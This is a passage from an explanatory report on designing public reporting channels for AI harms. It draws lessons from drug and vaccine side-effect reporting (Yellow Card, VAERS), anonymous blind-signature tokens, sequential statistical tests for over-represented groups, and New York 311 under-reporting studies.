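Reviewers may ask for evidence that a reporter cannot reasonably get. Oyama and colleagues describe a security company that reported leaked private keys and received no payment, because reviewers wanted proof that it could obtain only by carrying out an attack. Asking a claimant to prove that a model was involved would be just as unreasonable. It would be reasonable to ask for the month and the office, and somebody with access to the records could then check whether that office stopped any payments that month.

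Rate limits depend on recognising the sender. The credit bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to restrict internet addresses that send many complaints, and to register those with a legitimate reason to do so (National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*). Without an exception like this, a rate limit would treat a charity that helps fifty migrants a week the same way as a credit repair firm. Third-party reporting centres would need the exception too.

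Checking only a random sample of messages gives honest senders the least trouble. After a southern California regulator received many emails opposing clean air rules, its staff asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written them. At least three had not, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). Only five people replied, so the staff could tell that some emails were fake but not how many. The firm behind the campaign denies using AI to write the emails, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

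A larger sample, with checks that do not depend on replies, gives a more useful result. Suppose a charity receives 7,152 reports, checks 100 at random and finds that 90 are junk. The true share of junk is then probably between 83% and 94%, which leaves roughly 400 to 1,200 genuine reports. The charity still does not know which reports are genuine, but it knows that the full set is worth sorting, and a statistician can allow for the false ones when estimating the harm.

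Delaying publication would have helped in Scotland, where the first week's total made headlines and the surge had largely passed a fortnight later. If a channel checked a sample of reports before publishing monthly figures, protesters would have less reason to try for a record. The channel should still respond to reports without delay. If an updated model suddenly began to stop payments, the first genuine reports could look just like a flood of false ones, and somebody would need to read them that day.

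### One report per person, without a name

An identity check does not have to reveal a name to whoever reads the report. As Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out, a system can confirm only that a real person is responsible. One-use anonymous tokens do this with a blind signature, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. For benefit claimants, it could work like this:

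1. An adviser at a charity checks that the person has claimed benefits and notes that they have now collected their token.
2. The claimant's phone picks a long random serial number and disguises, or "blinds", it by combining it with a second random number.
3. The charity's computer signs the blinded number with a secret key. It never sees the serial number.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original serial number. The two together are the token.
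5. Weeks later, the claimant sends a report with the token. The receiving body checks the signature with the charity's public key and checks that nobody has used the serial number before. It then marks the number as spent.

The charity knows who collected a token but not its serial number. The receiving body sees the serial number but could not use it to trace the report to that person, even by comparing files with the charity.

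A small example shows how to remove the disguise. All calculations use remainders after division by 33. The public key is 3, so anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power of 3. The secret key is 7.

- The phone picks the serial number 5 and the disguise 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, or a remainder of 7, and sends the 7.
- The charity signs by raising 7 to the power of 7, which leaves a remainder of 28, and sends that back.
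- The phone divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets 14, the signature on 5.
- The receiving body raises 14 to the power of 3. The remainder is 5, which matches the serial number.

The charity saw only 7 and 28, while the report contains 5 and 14. A different serial number with a different disguise could also have produced the 7, so the 7 doesn't reveal the serial number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also scramble the serial number before signing, so nobody can choose a signature first and work backwards to a matching number.

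The mathematics protects only the token, so if one person collects a token on a quiet day and a report arrives an hour later, the timing gives the sender away. An internet address or the details of the case could do the same. If only people with a grievance collect tokens, the charity's list becomes a list of likely complainants. Offering a token to everyone who comes in for advice, on any subject, would be safer. The charity must also use the same key for everyone, because a separate key for each claimant would identify who sent each report.

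Tokens limit how many reports people can send, but a holder can still send a false one or give the token to someone else. A dishonest issuer could also sign thousands of tokens for people who do not exist. Publishing the number issued each month would help outsiders notice this, particularly if the number exceeded how many people the charity could have seen.

Some of the people with the most to report would have no token, including claimants who never received a letter or have lost it, people who share a phone with a violent partner, and migrants too frightened to approach even a charity. The relatives of someone in hospital might not qualify for one either. For people without a phone, the charity could let each visitor draw a sealed card with a printed code from a box, and keep no record of who drew which. This is less secure, because whoever printed the codes could use them. The receiving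 body could also accept reports without a token and count them separately. If too many reports arrived to read them all, it would read those with tokens first and check a random sample of the rest, so a frightened claimant's report would still have some chance of being read.

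## Drug and vaccine side-effect reports: finding warnings in incomplete data

Most people with something to report never write to the channel, so its data would be incomplete even if every report were true. Drug regulators have worked with incomplete data since the 1960s. They collect reports of suspected side effects and look for reactions that are reported unusually often for one product.

Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after thalidomide, a drug many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) since 1990.

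### From a suspicion to a changed label

Neither system requires proof. Patients and doctors can report a suspicion, according to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, and VAERS accepts reports from people who are unsure whether a vaccine caused the problem. An AI reporting channel would need the same rule for the benefits claimant, who cannot prove that a model was involved.

| | Yellow Card | VAERS |
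|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Health professionals, patients and their representatives | Anyone |
| Who must report | Drug companies | Vaccine manufacturers; health professionals, for certain events |
| Identity | The reporter's name and contact details, in confidence | Details of the patient and the reporter, which the public cannot see |
| What the reporter hears | An acknowledgement, and questions if necessary | A confirmation with an identification number, and questions if essential details are missing |

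Both systems are therefore confidential, not anonymous. VAERS staff use the patient's identity to request medical records from hospitals when a report describes a serious event. Anyone who knowingly files a false report commits a federal crime.

A patient who develops a rash after taking a new antibiotic can report it by filling in a Yellow Card online. The report goes into a database that uses a standard medical dictionary, so "welts" and "hives" count as the same reaction. MHRA staff review fatal and serious reports every week, and software searches the database for unusual combinations of drug and reaction. Such a combination is a "signal", a possible link that doctors did not previously know about or fully understand. According to *Guidance on adverse drug reactions*, a signal is not a confirmed side effect. Specialists then meet and either close the case or order a fuller assessment,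 which can lead to a new warning on the label.

American officials can test a VAERS signal in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to medical records. It includes people with and without reactions, so researchers can calculate how often a reaction occurs. According to the FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers*, the agency may respond by changing the label, warning doctors and the public, or requiring the manufacturer to do more studies.

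A few reports can start this process. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of babies who developed a dangerous bowel blockage called intussusception after getting a new rotavirus vaccine. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while researchers investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

People who report rarely learn whether their report made a difference. The MHRA's *What happens after you report?* warns that a report "won't always result in an immediate change" but says it will add to knowledge about the product. The review *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* includes a Canadian interview study in which patients complained of hearing nothing back.

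A VAERS report does not start a compensation claim either. Patients have to apply to a separate programme, which has awarded about $5 billion for some 12,300 injuries and deaths since 1988.

### How many cases are missing

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked intensively for side effects, for example in hospital patients, and checked how many of those side effects had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not reached it, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

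Doctors do not reliably report even severe reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported.

VAERS shows how much the reporting rate can vary within one system. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), Miller, McNeil and colleagues divided VAERS reports per dose by cases per dose in the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The table combines some of their results with earlier estimates they cite.

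| Event | Vaccine | Share of cases that reached VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | Seasonal flu | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis | Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% |
| Intussusception | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 swine flu | 76% |

Severity explains why polio ranks far above a rash, but not why the figure for anaphylaxis varies from 13% to 76%. Miller and colleagues suggest that a publicity drive may have helped in 2009, when officials put VAERS details on vaccination cards.

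Reporting also seems to have differed between groups who received the same vaccine. Among men aged 17 to 44 who had the swine flu vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports per million of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, from the US military and 0.93 per million from civilians. Miller and colleagues estimate that VAERS captured 55% of the military cases and as few as 15% of the civilian ones, possibly because the armed forces had a policy on reporting to VAERS. The vaccine may therefore not have been more dangerous for soldiers, even though their reported rate was over three times as high.

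These estimates are rough because they assume that soldiers and civilians developed the syndrome at the same underlying rate, and they rest on five military and eight civilian reports. Another estimate, that VAERS captured 64% of Guillain-Barré cases after human papillomavirus vaccination, relies on a single case in the medical records, and a second case in those records would have halved it.

### Reports from patients themselves

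Until 2005, patients in Britain had to rely on a health professional to submit a Yellow Card for them. By 2022, the public supplied 23% of reports, excluding those about COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

Anthony Avery and colleagues evaluated the change in 2011. In the first two years, patients sent 5,180 of 26,129 reports, or about 20%. They typically described three suspected reactions per report, while professionals described two, and they wrote more about how a reaction had affected their work, moods and family life. Patients also reported possible side effects that professionals had not. However, only 8.5% of about 2,000 people surveyed for the same project had heard of the scheme.

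Patients who report side effects directly don't have to persuade a doctor to do it, but they may still face a language barrier. The MHRA publishes information about Yellow Card in other languages but requires all reports to be in English, so patients who can't write in English need a translator. VAERS has a Spanish version of its website.

There is much less evidence on whether poorer people or ethnic minorities report a smaller share of their side effects. A low number of reports from a group isn't enough to show this, because its members may have taken less of the drug or had fewer reactions. Researchers would need an independent count of reactions in each group, taken from a source like the medical records that Miller and colleagues used.

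### The proportional reporting ratio

If most cases go unreported and nobody knows how many people took a drug, a regulator cannot calculate how often it causes harm. But the regulator can use disproportionality analysis to check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

The MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality* gives a made-up example with 100 reports. Twenty are about paracetamol, ten are about rhabdomyolysis (a breakdown of muscle tissue), and eight are about both. The other counts in the table can be calculated from these.

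| | Muscle breakdown | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All other drugs | 2 | 78 | 80 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two rows. If *a* and *b* are the numbers in the first row and *c* and *d* those in the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Muscle breakdown accounts for 8 of 20 paracetamol reports (40%) and 2 of 80 reports about other drugs (2.5%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16. A ratio of 1 would mean the reaction was equally common in both sets of reports.

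The method can work with incomplete data because some kinds of underreporting cancel out. If paracetamol users reported every reaction half as often, the first row would be 4, 6 and 10, and the PRR would still be 16. But if they reported muscle breakdown less often and other reactions as often as before, the PRR would fall.

The MHRA once used the PRR but now uses a related measure that compares the actual number of reports with an expected number. In the example, 20% of all reports concern paracetamol and 10% concern muscle breakdown. If the two were unrelated, about 2% of reports, or two in all, would mention both. The database contains eight, four times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the eight reports also count towards the expected number. In a large database that no single drug or reaction dominates, the two measures are roughly equal.

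Either ratio can be misleading when numbers are small. If a regulator expects 0.1 reports of a rare combination and receives one, the ratio is 10, even though that report could be a coincidence. The MHRA's software therefore adjusts such ratios towards 1, most strongly when the expected number is small. For established medicines, the software normally flags a serious reaction only if there are at least three reports, an adjusted ratio of at least 2.5 and a cautious lower estimate of at least 1.8.

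Statistical filters like these remove about 85% of drug and reaction pairs. Some reports, including those about deaths, children and medical conditions on a watch list, get attention even if they do not meet the thresholds. A channel for AI harms could likewise have an adviser read every report of an eviction, however few there are.

To use the PRR, a charity would also need reports about other benefits offices. Suppose 30 of 100 reports about offices that use the fraud model involve wrongly stopped payments, compared with 10 of 100 about offices that don't. The PRR is 3, which would justify asking for the records. If every office used the same model, the charity would have no offices without the model to compare against, and the ratio could stay near 1 however much harm the model did.

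### How headlines and lawsuits change the ratio

Publicity can raise a ratio without any increase in harm. Suppose a newspaper links paracetamol to muscle breakdown, and 20 people who would otherwise have stayed silent report it. Muscle breakdown now accounts for 28 of 40 paracetamol reports, or 70%, and the PRR rises from 16 to 28.

Publicity about another drug can have the opposite effect, which statisticians call masking. Suppose lawyers advertise for people who suffered muscle breakdown after taking a cholesterol drug, and 40 of them send reports. Now 42 of the 120 reports about drugs other than paracetamol, or 35%, mention muscle breakdown. The PRR for paracetamol falls from 16 to about 1.1, even though the reports about paracetamol haven't changed.

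In a 2006 article in *Pediatrics*, Michael Goodman and James Nordin found that many VAERS reports of autism were connected with litigation, as were most reports about thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. An increase in such reports may reflect a new court case instead of a new danger, although a lawyer's involvement does not make a report false.

Yellow Card's largest surge in reports came with the COVID-19 vaccines. The scheme received about 40,000 reports a year before the pandemic. In 2021 it received about 425,000 on those vaccines and 64,000 on everything else, an increase the MHRA attributes partly to greater awareness of the scheme. To keep the new reports from distorting its calculations, the agency compared vaccines with other vaccines, and separately with medicines and vaccines together.

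A benefits charity could record the dates of news stories about the fraud model and compare reports from before and after each one. If reports increased straight after a story, the charity would have reason to check a sample of the new ones before announcing that harm had risen. The new reports could still be correct, because claimants may have first learned about the model from the story.

### VAERS counts in American vaccine policy

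A VAERS count can be too high as well as too low, because people also report illnesses that happened to follow a vaccination. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* says that investigations find that most reported events are unrelated to the vaccine. The reports are public, so anyone can add them up.

Such totals have long been popular with opponents of vaccines. One mistake is to assume that vaccine batches with more reports are more dangerous. The Washington Informer explains that a batch of 100,000 doses will normally produce more reports than a batch of 3,000, and the public cannot correct for this because manufacturers keep batch sizes secret.

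VAERS became a political issue after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had founded an anti-vaccine group, took over as health secretary in 2025. Peter Marks, the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, left that year. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that Marks said he left partly because he had tried to stop Kennedy from having unrestricted access to VAERS. Marks said he had been willing to make the system more transparent.

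In May 2025, the CDC and FDA began to publish second reports about the same patient and dose, such as a mother's report of a reaction that her child's doctor had already reported. The agencies presented the change as greater openness and warned that the extra reports did not describe extra events. Someone who compares totals from before and after the change without reading the warning will mistake the extra reports for an increase in events.

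Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for Kennedy's department, told KFF Health News that VAERS was "designed to fail" and accused the CDC of suppressing information about injuries. She said the department was building systems that would measure risks and benefits accurately, but did not respond to a request for details.

Research based on VAERS has caused disputes too. In June 2026, Kennedy demanded that a toxicology journal explain why it had retracted Neil Z. Miller's *Vaccines and sudden infant death* (2021), according to Techdirt. The article drew on infant deaths in VAERS, many of them within days of a vaccination. But parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine and report a death when the death happens the next day than when it happens two months later, so reported deaths would cluster soon after vaccination even if vaccines had caused none of them.

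In October 2026, US Health Secretary Kennedy's department announced a plan to find more vaccine injuries. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that the government proposes to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS and will require electronic health records to capture them. Aboulenein writes that the measures appear to be part of Kennedy's long effort to spread doubt about vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics says that researchers already test childhood vaccines in trials and monitor them after approval. The department is also trying to recommend fewer childhood vaccines, a change that a federal court partly blocked in March.

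Kennedy's department is right that VAERS misses many cases, and not all such criticism comes from opponents of vaccines. *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) describes a medical journal's investigation alleging that officials knew their method might miss harms, including rare heart inflammation. But missing reports do not show that vaccines are more dangerous than scientists think, because estimates from medical records do not depend on anyone filing a report. Paying doctors to file reports could help VAERS detect rare reactions sooner. It would also increase the number of reports even if vaccines were exactly as safe as before, so that increase would not be new evidence of harm.

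### Reports about AI medical devices

American manufacturers and hospitals report faulty medical devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. Cohen (2025) describes the first systematic assessment of how well this works for AI. The study examined reports about some 950 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system was insufficient for judging whether they were safe and effective.

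Reports about individual patients are better at revealing that a pump has stopped working than that a model has gradually become less accurate. If a model misses more tumours in one ethnic group, each missed tumour may look like an ordinary mistake by a doctor. To see the pattern, investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, what result it gave, which groups the patients belonged to and how many patients the model had assessed correctly.

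Staff may not connect a mistake with the software. Two American health systems, MedStar Health and Duke Health, have decided to let staff mark a safety report as involving AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research centre at MedStar, called MedStar's version "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. He also described simulations in which 75% of doctors checking AI-written replies to patients missed an error in the draft. Duke has clinicians who know about AI review some of the reports, which could help when the person reporting a problem did not recognise its cause.

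In Britain, Yellow Card covers AI that qualifies as a medical device, according to the MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme*, but some of its rules suit physical equipment better. The MHRA advises people to keep a faulty device for examination, but a patient cannot keep software that runs on a hospital's computers and may change with the next update. People can report a drug reaction by telephone, but not a device problem. The MHRA tells patients who cannot report a device problem online to send an email, which is little help to someone without internet access.

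The FDA is replacing its separate databases with a single system, AEMS. In March 2026 the FDA said AEMS would take over from MAUDE in May. A shared database should make reports easier to search, but it cannot supply a model's version number that the reporter left out.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a reporting system for AI in general, in which companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events and reports of lesser harms would be voluntary. They argue that a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or fill the system with poor reports. Companies might have to report a death that followed a chatbot's advice, but probably not a wrongly stopped benefit payment. Reporting the stopped payment would then be voluntary, and voluntary reporting in medicine has missed most cases.

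## Estimating harm when some groups report less than others

A charity that collects reports about only one fraud model cannot use the proportional reporting ratio, but it can still compare groups of people. If migrants' share of the reports is much larger than their share of the claimants the model scores, the model may be harming them more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that the charity could run as reports arrive.

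### Over-representation, risk and reporting

Suppose migrants make up 20% of the claimants the model scores but send 35% of the reports. Their over-representation is 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. The test raises an alarm when the evidence shows this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. The two causes combine in a simple way:

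1. A group's share of the reports divided by its share of the people equals its reports per person divided by the average reports per person.
2. Reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by reports per harm.
3. Dividing the group's figures by the average figures therefore gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's reports per harm divided by the average reports per harm.

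Suppose the model scores 2,000 migrants and 8,000 citizens, and wrongly stops payments to 120 of the migrants (6%) and 240 of the citizens (3%). The average rate is 3.6%, so the migrants' relative risk is 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67. If half of the people harmed in each group report it, migrants send 60 of the 180 reports, and their over-representation is also 1.67. But if only a quarter of the harmed migrants report, while half of the harmed citizens still do, migrants send 30 of the 150 reports. That is 20%, the same as their share of claimants, so the reports give no sign that the model harms migrants at twice the rate of citizens.

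The charity does not know each group's relative reporting, so it has to assume an upper limit. In an example from Dai and colleagues, no group sends more than 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average. If a group's over-representation is at least 1.75, its relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the system harms the group at least 40% more often than average. A charity can also start with a relative risk it considers unacceptable, such as 1.4, and multiply it by 1.25 to get an over-representation threshold of 1.75.

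A second formula allows for reports from people whom the system did not harm. Let *h* be the share of the group that the system harmed. Let *T* be the number of reports per harmed member and *F* the number per unharmed member, both divided by the average number of reports per person in the whole population. Then:

over-representation = T × h + F × (1 − h)

h = (over-representation − F) / (T − F)

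The second line holds as long as harmed people report more than unharmed people. If a group's over-representation is 1.5, *T* is 2 and *F* is 1, the system harmed half of the group.

Both formulas depend on an accurate figure for each group's share of the population. If the charity thinks migrants are 20% of scored claimants when they are 30%, they will seem over-represented by a factor of 1.5 even if the model treats everyone alike. The benefits office has the right figure but may not publish it. The test also works better for minorities than for majorities. A group that makes up 60% of claimants can never reach a ratio of 1.75, because it would have to send 105% of the reports.

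### Testing after every report

A charity could use an ordinary statistical test if it waited for 100 reports and tested them once. But it would want to learn about a faulty model sooner, so it would check after every report, and each check adds to the risk of mistaking coincidence for a pattern. If it tested after each of ten equal batches of reports, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk could reach about 19%. If it never stopped checking, a false alarm could become practically certain.

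Dai and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold. Their simplest test counts the reports from a group and raises the alarm after *t* reports if the count reaches:

tβm + ½ √(2.07 t ln(k(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here *m* is the group's share of the population, *β* is the over-representation threshold, *k* is the number of groups tested, and *α* is the risk the charity accepts of raising at least one false alarm. The first term is the expected count for a group exactly at the threshold, and the second is a safety margin.

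Suppose again that migrants are 20% of claimants, the threshold is 1.75, and the charity accepts a 10% risk. If migrants were exactly at the threshold, they would send about 35 of the first 100 reports. A single test after those 100 reports would raise the alarm if 42 came from migrants, but the repeated test requires 54. After 1,000 reports it requires 412, only 62 more than the expected 350.

The test eventually flags any group that is truly above the threshold, because the margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports, while a real excess grows in proportion to that number. If the gap between a group's true share of reports and the threshold is half as large, the test needs about four times as many reports. It therefore tends to flag the larger of two equally over-represented groups first, which is a drawback for small minorities. Testing more groups makes less difference.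 Testing ten groups instead of one raises the required count after 100 reports from 54 to 57.

Another version of the test works like a series of bets. The charity starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that each report will come from a migrant. One possible bet size multiplies the money by 1.325 if the report comes from a migrant and by 0.825 if it doesn't. If 35% of reports come from migrants, the money stays the same on average, because 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1. When the money doesn't grow on average, it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. The charity can therefore raise the alarm at £10 and keep its risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, however often it checks. If 60% of reports came from migrants, the money would typically reach £10 after about 25 reports.

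With 29 groups, the charity would start each one with its own £1 and raise the alarm when any group's total reached £290. The full method also adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier reports.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

Dai and colleagues applied their tests to reports of myocarditis, a form of heart inflammation, that VAERS received after COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021. Researchers now know that the vaccines raised the risk mainly for young men, and the aim was to see how soon the reports could have revealed this. The tests covered 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% risk of a false alarm.

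The lowest threshold was 2. It assumes that unharmed members of any group report at most twice as often as the average person, so the reports from a group with a higher rate must include some real cases. The table gives the date when each test flagged a group and the number of myocarditis reports that VAERS had received by then. The approximate count test uses a smaller safety margin than the strict one, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports.

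| Test | Men aged 18–29, threshold 2 | Men aged 18–29, threshold 3 | Males aged 12–17, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Strict count | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |

Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The tests flagged the younger group later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until 10 May. The studies that confirmed the pattern among young men appeared later still.

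The result is encouraging, but it depended on some hindsight because somebody had to choose myocarditis out of all the possible side effects. Doctors' case studies in early 2021 might have suggested it, though. The researchers also lacked vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they multiplied the share for each age band by the share for each sex. This assumes the balance of men and women was the same at every age.

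The order of the reports also helped. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the approximate test flagged a group within 100 reports every time, the betting test did so about 80 times, and the strict test about 20 times.

### Mortgage refusals

The second trial used real decisions but simulated reports. Journalists had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income.

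No reporting channel had existed, so the researchers invented three patterns of reporting. In the first, applicants with healthy finances had a 90% chance of reporting a refusal, and those with the worst finances had a 10% chance. In the second, everyone who was refused reported it. The third reversed the first pattern's chances, so most reports came from people the lender might have had good reason to refuse. The table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm.

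| Threshold | Mostly healthy finances | Everyone refused | Mostly poor finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first groups the betting test flagged did have a high risk. Depending on the threshold and the pattern, lenders had refused their financially healthy members 1.65 to 1.98 times as often as average. The approximate count test was faster but less reliable. When the threshold was 1.6 and finances were mostly poor, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, and the first groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

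A small increase in the threshold can greatly delay the alarm. A charity that receives ten reports a week would need over a year to collect 638 reports and more than 30 years to collect 16,425. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it if the alarm comes quickly, which is mathematically valid and requires no new data.

### When a harmed group raises no alarm

In the mortgage simulation, people's chance of reporting depended on their finances. The researchers did not simulate a group that stays silent out of fear, which is the case that matters most for a channel meant for migrants.

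Suppose a model scores 1,000 migrants and 9,000 citizens, and wrongly stops payments to 120 migrants (12%) and 280 citizens (about 3%). The overall rate is 4%, so the migrants' relative risk is 3. Of those harmed, 18 migrants (15%) and 182 citizens (65%) report it. The average reporting rate is 50%, so the migrants' relative reporting is 0.3. Their over-representation in the reports is therefore 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Migrants suffered 30% of the harm but sent only 9% of the reports, slightly less than their 10% share of claimants. The test therefore does not flag a disparity, however many reports arrive. Reporting gaps of about this size occur in practice, for example between American soldiers and civilians in VAERS.

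The assumed limit of 1.25 protects the benefits office from a false alarm about a group that reports readily, but it doesn't protect a group that reports too little. The charity can therefore trust an alarm more than the absence of one. If migrants are over-represented even though they report less readily than average, their true relative risk must be higher than the over-representation suggests.

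If the charity knew that migrants' relative reporting was 0.3, it could correct for this by setting the threshold for migrants at 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 to detect a relative risk of 1.4. In their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues list three ways to handle differences in reporting: accept the reports as they are, make assumptions about who reports, or collect other information, for example by verifying some reports. A correction this large needs other information, because a charity that guessed the relative reporting could produce almost any result it wanted.

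### Repeat reports to New York's 311 line

Reporting rates can be measured without knowing how many problems exist. New Yorkers call 311 to tell the city about problems such as potholes and fallen trees. If one neighbourhood reports fewer damaged trees than another, it may have fewer of them or its residents may report them less. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguished between these explanations by looking at repeat reports of the same problem.

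The first report shows that the problem exists. From then until an inspector arrives, the number of further reports shows how readily people report it. Let *Mᵢ* be the number of repeat reports about problem *i*, and let *sᵢ* and *eᵢ* be the times at which the counting starts and ends. The estimated reporting speed is:

λ = ΣMᵢ / Σ(eᵢ − sᵢ)

Suppose a neighbourhood has three damaged trees. Inspectors arrive 4, 6 and 10 days after the first report of each tree, and residents send 2, 0 and 3 more reports in those periods. That is 5 reports in 20 days, or 0.25 a day. At that rate, residents would take an average of four days to first report a new problem. The chance that somebody reports a problem within the *d* days it lasts is 1 − e^(−λd), where λ is the daily reporting rate. For a problem that lasts four days, the chance is about 63%.

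The formula assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. The researchers also have to choose the end of the counting period carefully, because if they always stopped just before the second report, they would never find a repeat.

Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The parks department had marked which requests concerned the same problem, and it provided coded caller details so that the researchers could remove repeats from the same person. The researchers estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, it took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. People reported problems faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and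 more white residents. Results from about 949,000 requests in Chicago were broadly similar, although some of the links between reporting speed and income or other characteristics differed.

The researchers tested their predictions using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. They knew roughly when the storm damage had happened, so they could compare the real delays with the predicted ones. After they sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. For individual problems it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing types of problem or places than at predicting a single delay.

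The findings could change where the city sends inspectors. The parks department was considering sending more of them to neighbourhoods that report slowly, instead of waiting for residents there to call.

Some AI harms would also produce repeat reports. If a city's chatbot gives everyone the wrong deadline for a housing application, many people can report the same error until somebody corrects it. But a stopped payment affects one household, and Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat.

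A charity can't get round this by treating a faulty update as one problem and each household's report as a repeat. An update that harmed 200 migrants and 50 citizens could produce more reports from migrants even if migrants were less willing to report. The charity would still have to know how many people in each group the update had harmed, which is what it was trying to find out.

### Inspections, surveys and outreach

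Another solution is to look for harm in places chosen without using reports. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9.6 million 311 reports from New York with about a million of the city's official inspections. The study uses only inspections that were not prompted by a report, such as rat inspections that covered whole blocks in turn. These inspections covered only five of 139 types of problem, but they showed how reporting differed between neighbourhoods with similar conditions.

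A model trained on reports alone barely predicted the inspectors' ratings, with a correlation of 0.10. Adding inspection data raised the correlation to 0.53. Reports helped most where inspections were scarce and reports reflected real conditions, which they do not always do. Balachandar and colleagues cite a study in Washington, D.C., in which residents' reports of rats did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

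The equivalent for the fraud model would be to recheck a random sample of stopped payments, whether or not anyone had complained. The benefits office could do this from its files. A charity without access to the files could choose hostels, community centres and language classes at random and ask people there whether their payments had stopped. This would reach some people who would never fill in a form, though it would miss those who never go to such places.

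A follow-up survey of people the model harmed can measure reporting rates directly, as FRA's surveys of hate crime victims do. In the example with 1,000 migrants, an accurate survey would show reporting rates of 15% for migrants and 65% for citizens. The charity could then divide each group's reports by its rate, which gives 18 ÷ 0.15 = 120 harmed migrants and 182 ÷ 0.65 = 280 harmed citizens.

A small survey would be much less useful. Suppose the charity finds only 20 harmed migrants, of whom 3 had reported. The estimated reporting rate is 15%, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The estimated number of harmed migrants would then range from about 50 to more than 500. People who are afraid to report may also be afraid to answer a survey, in which case hard garbling might help.

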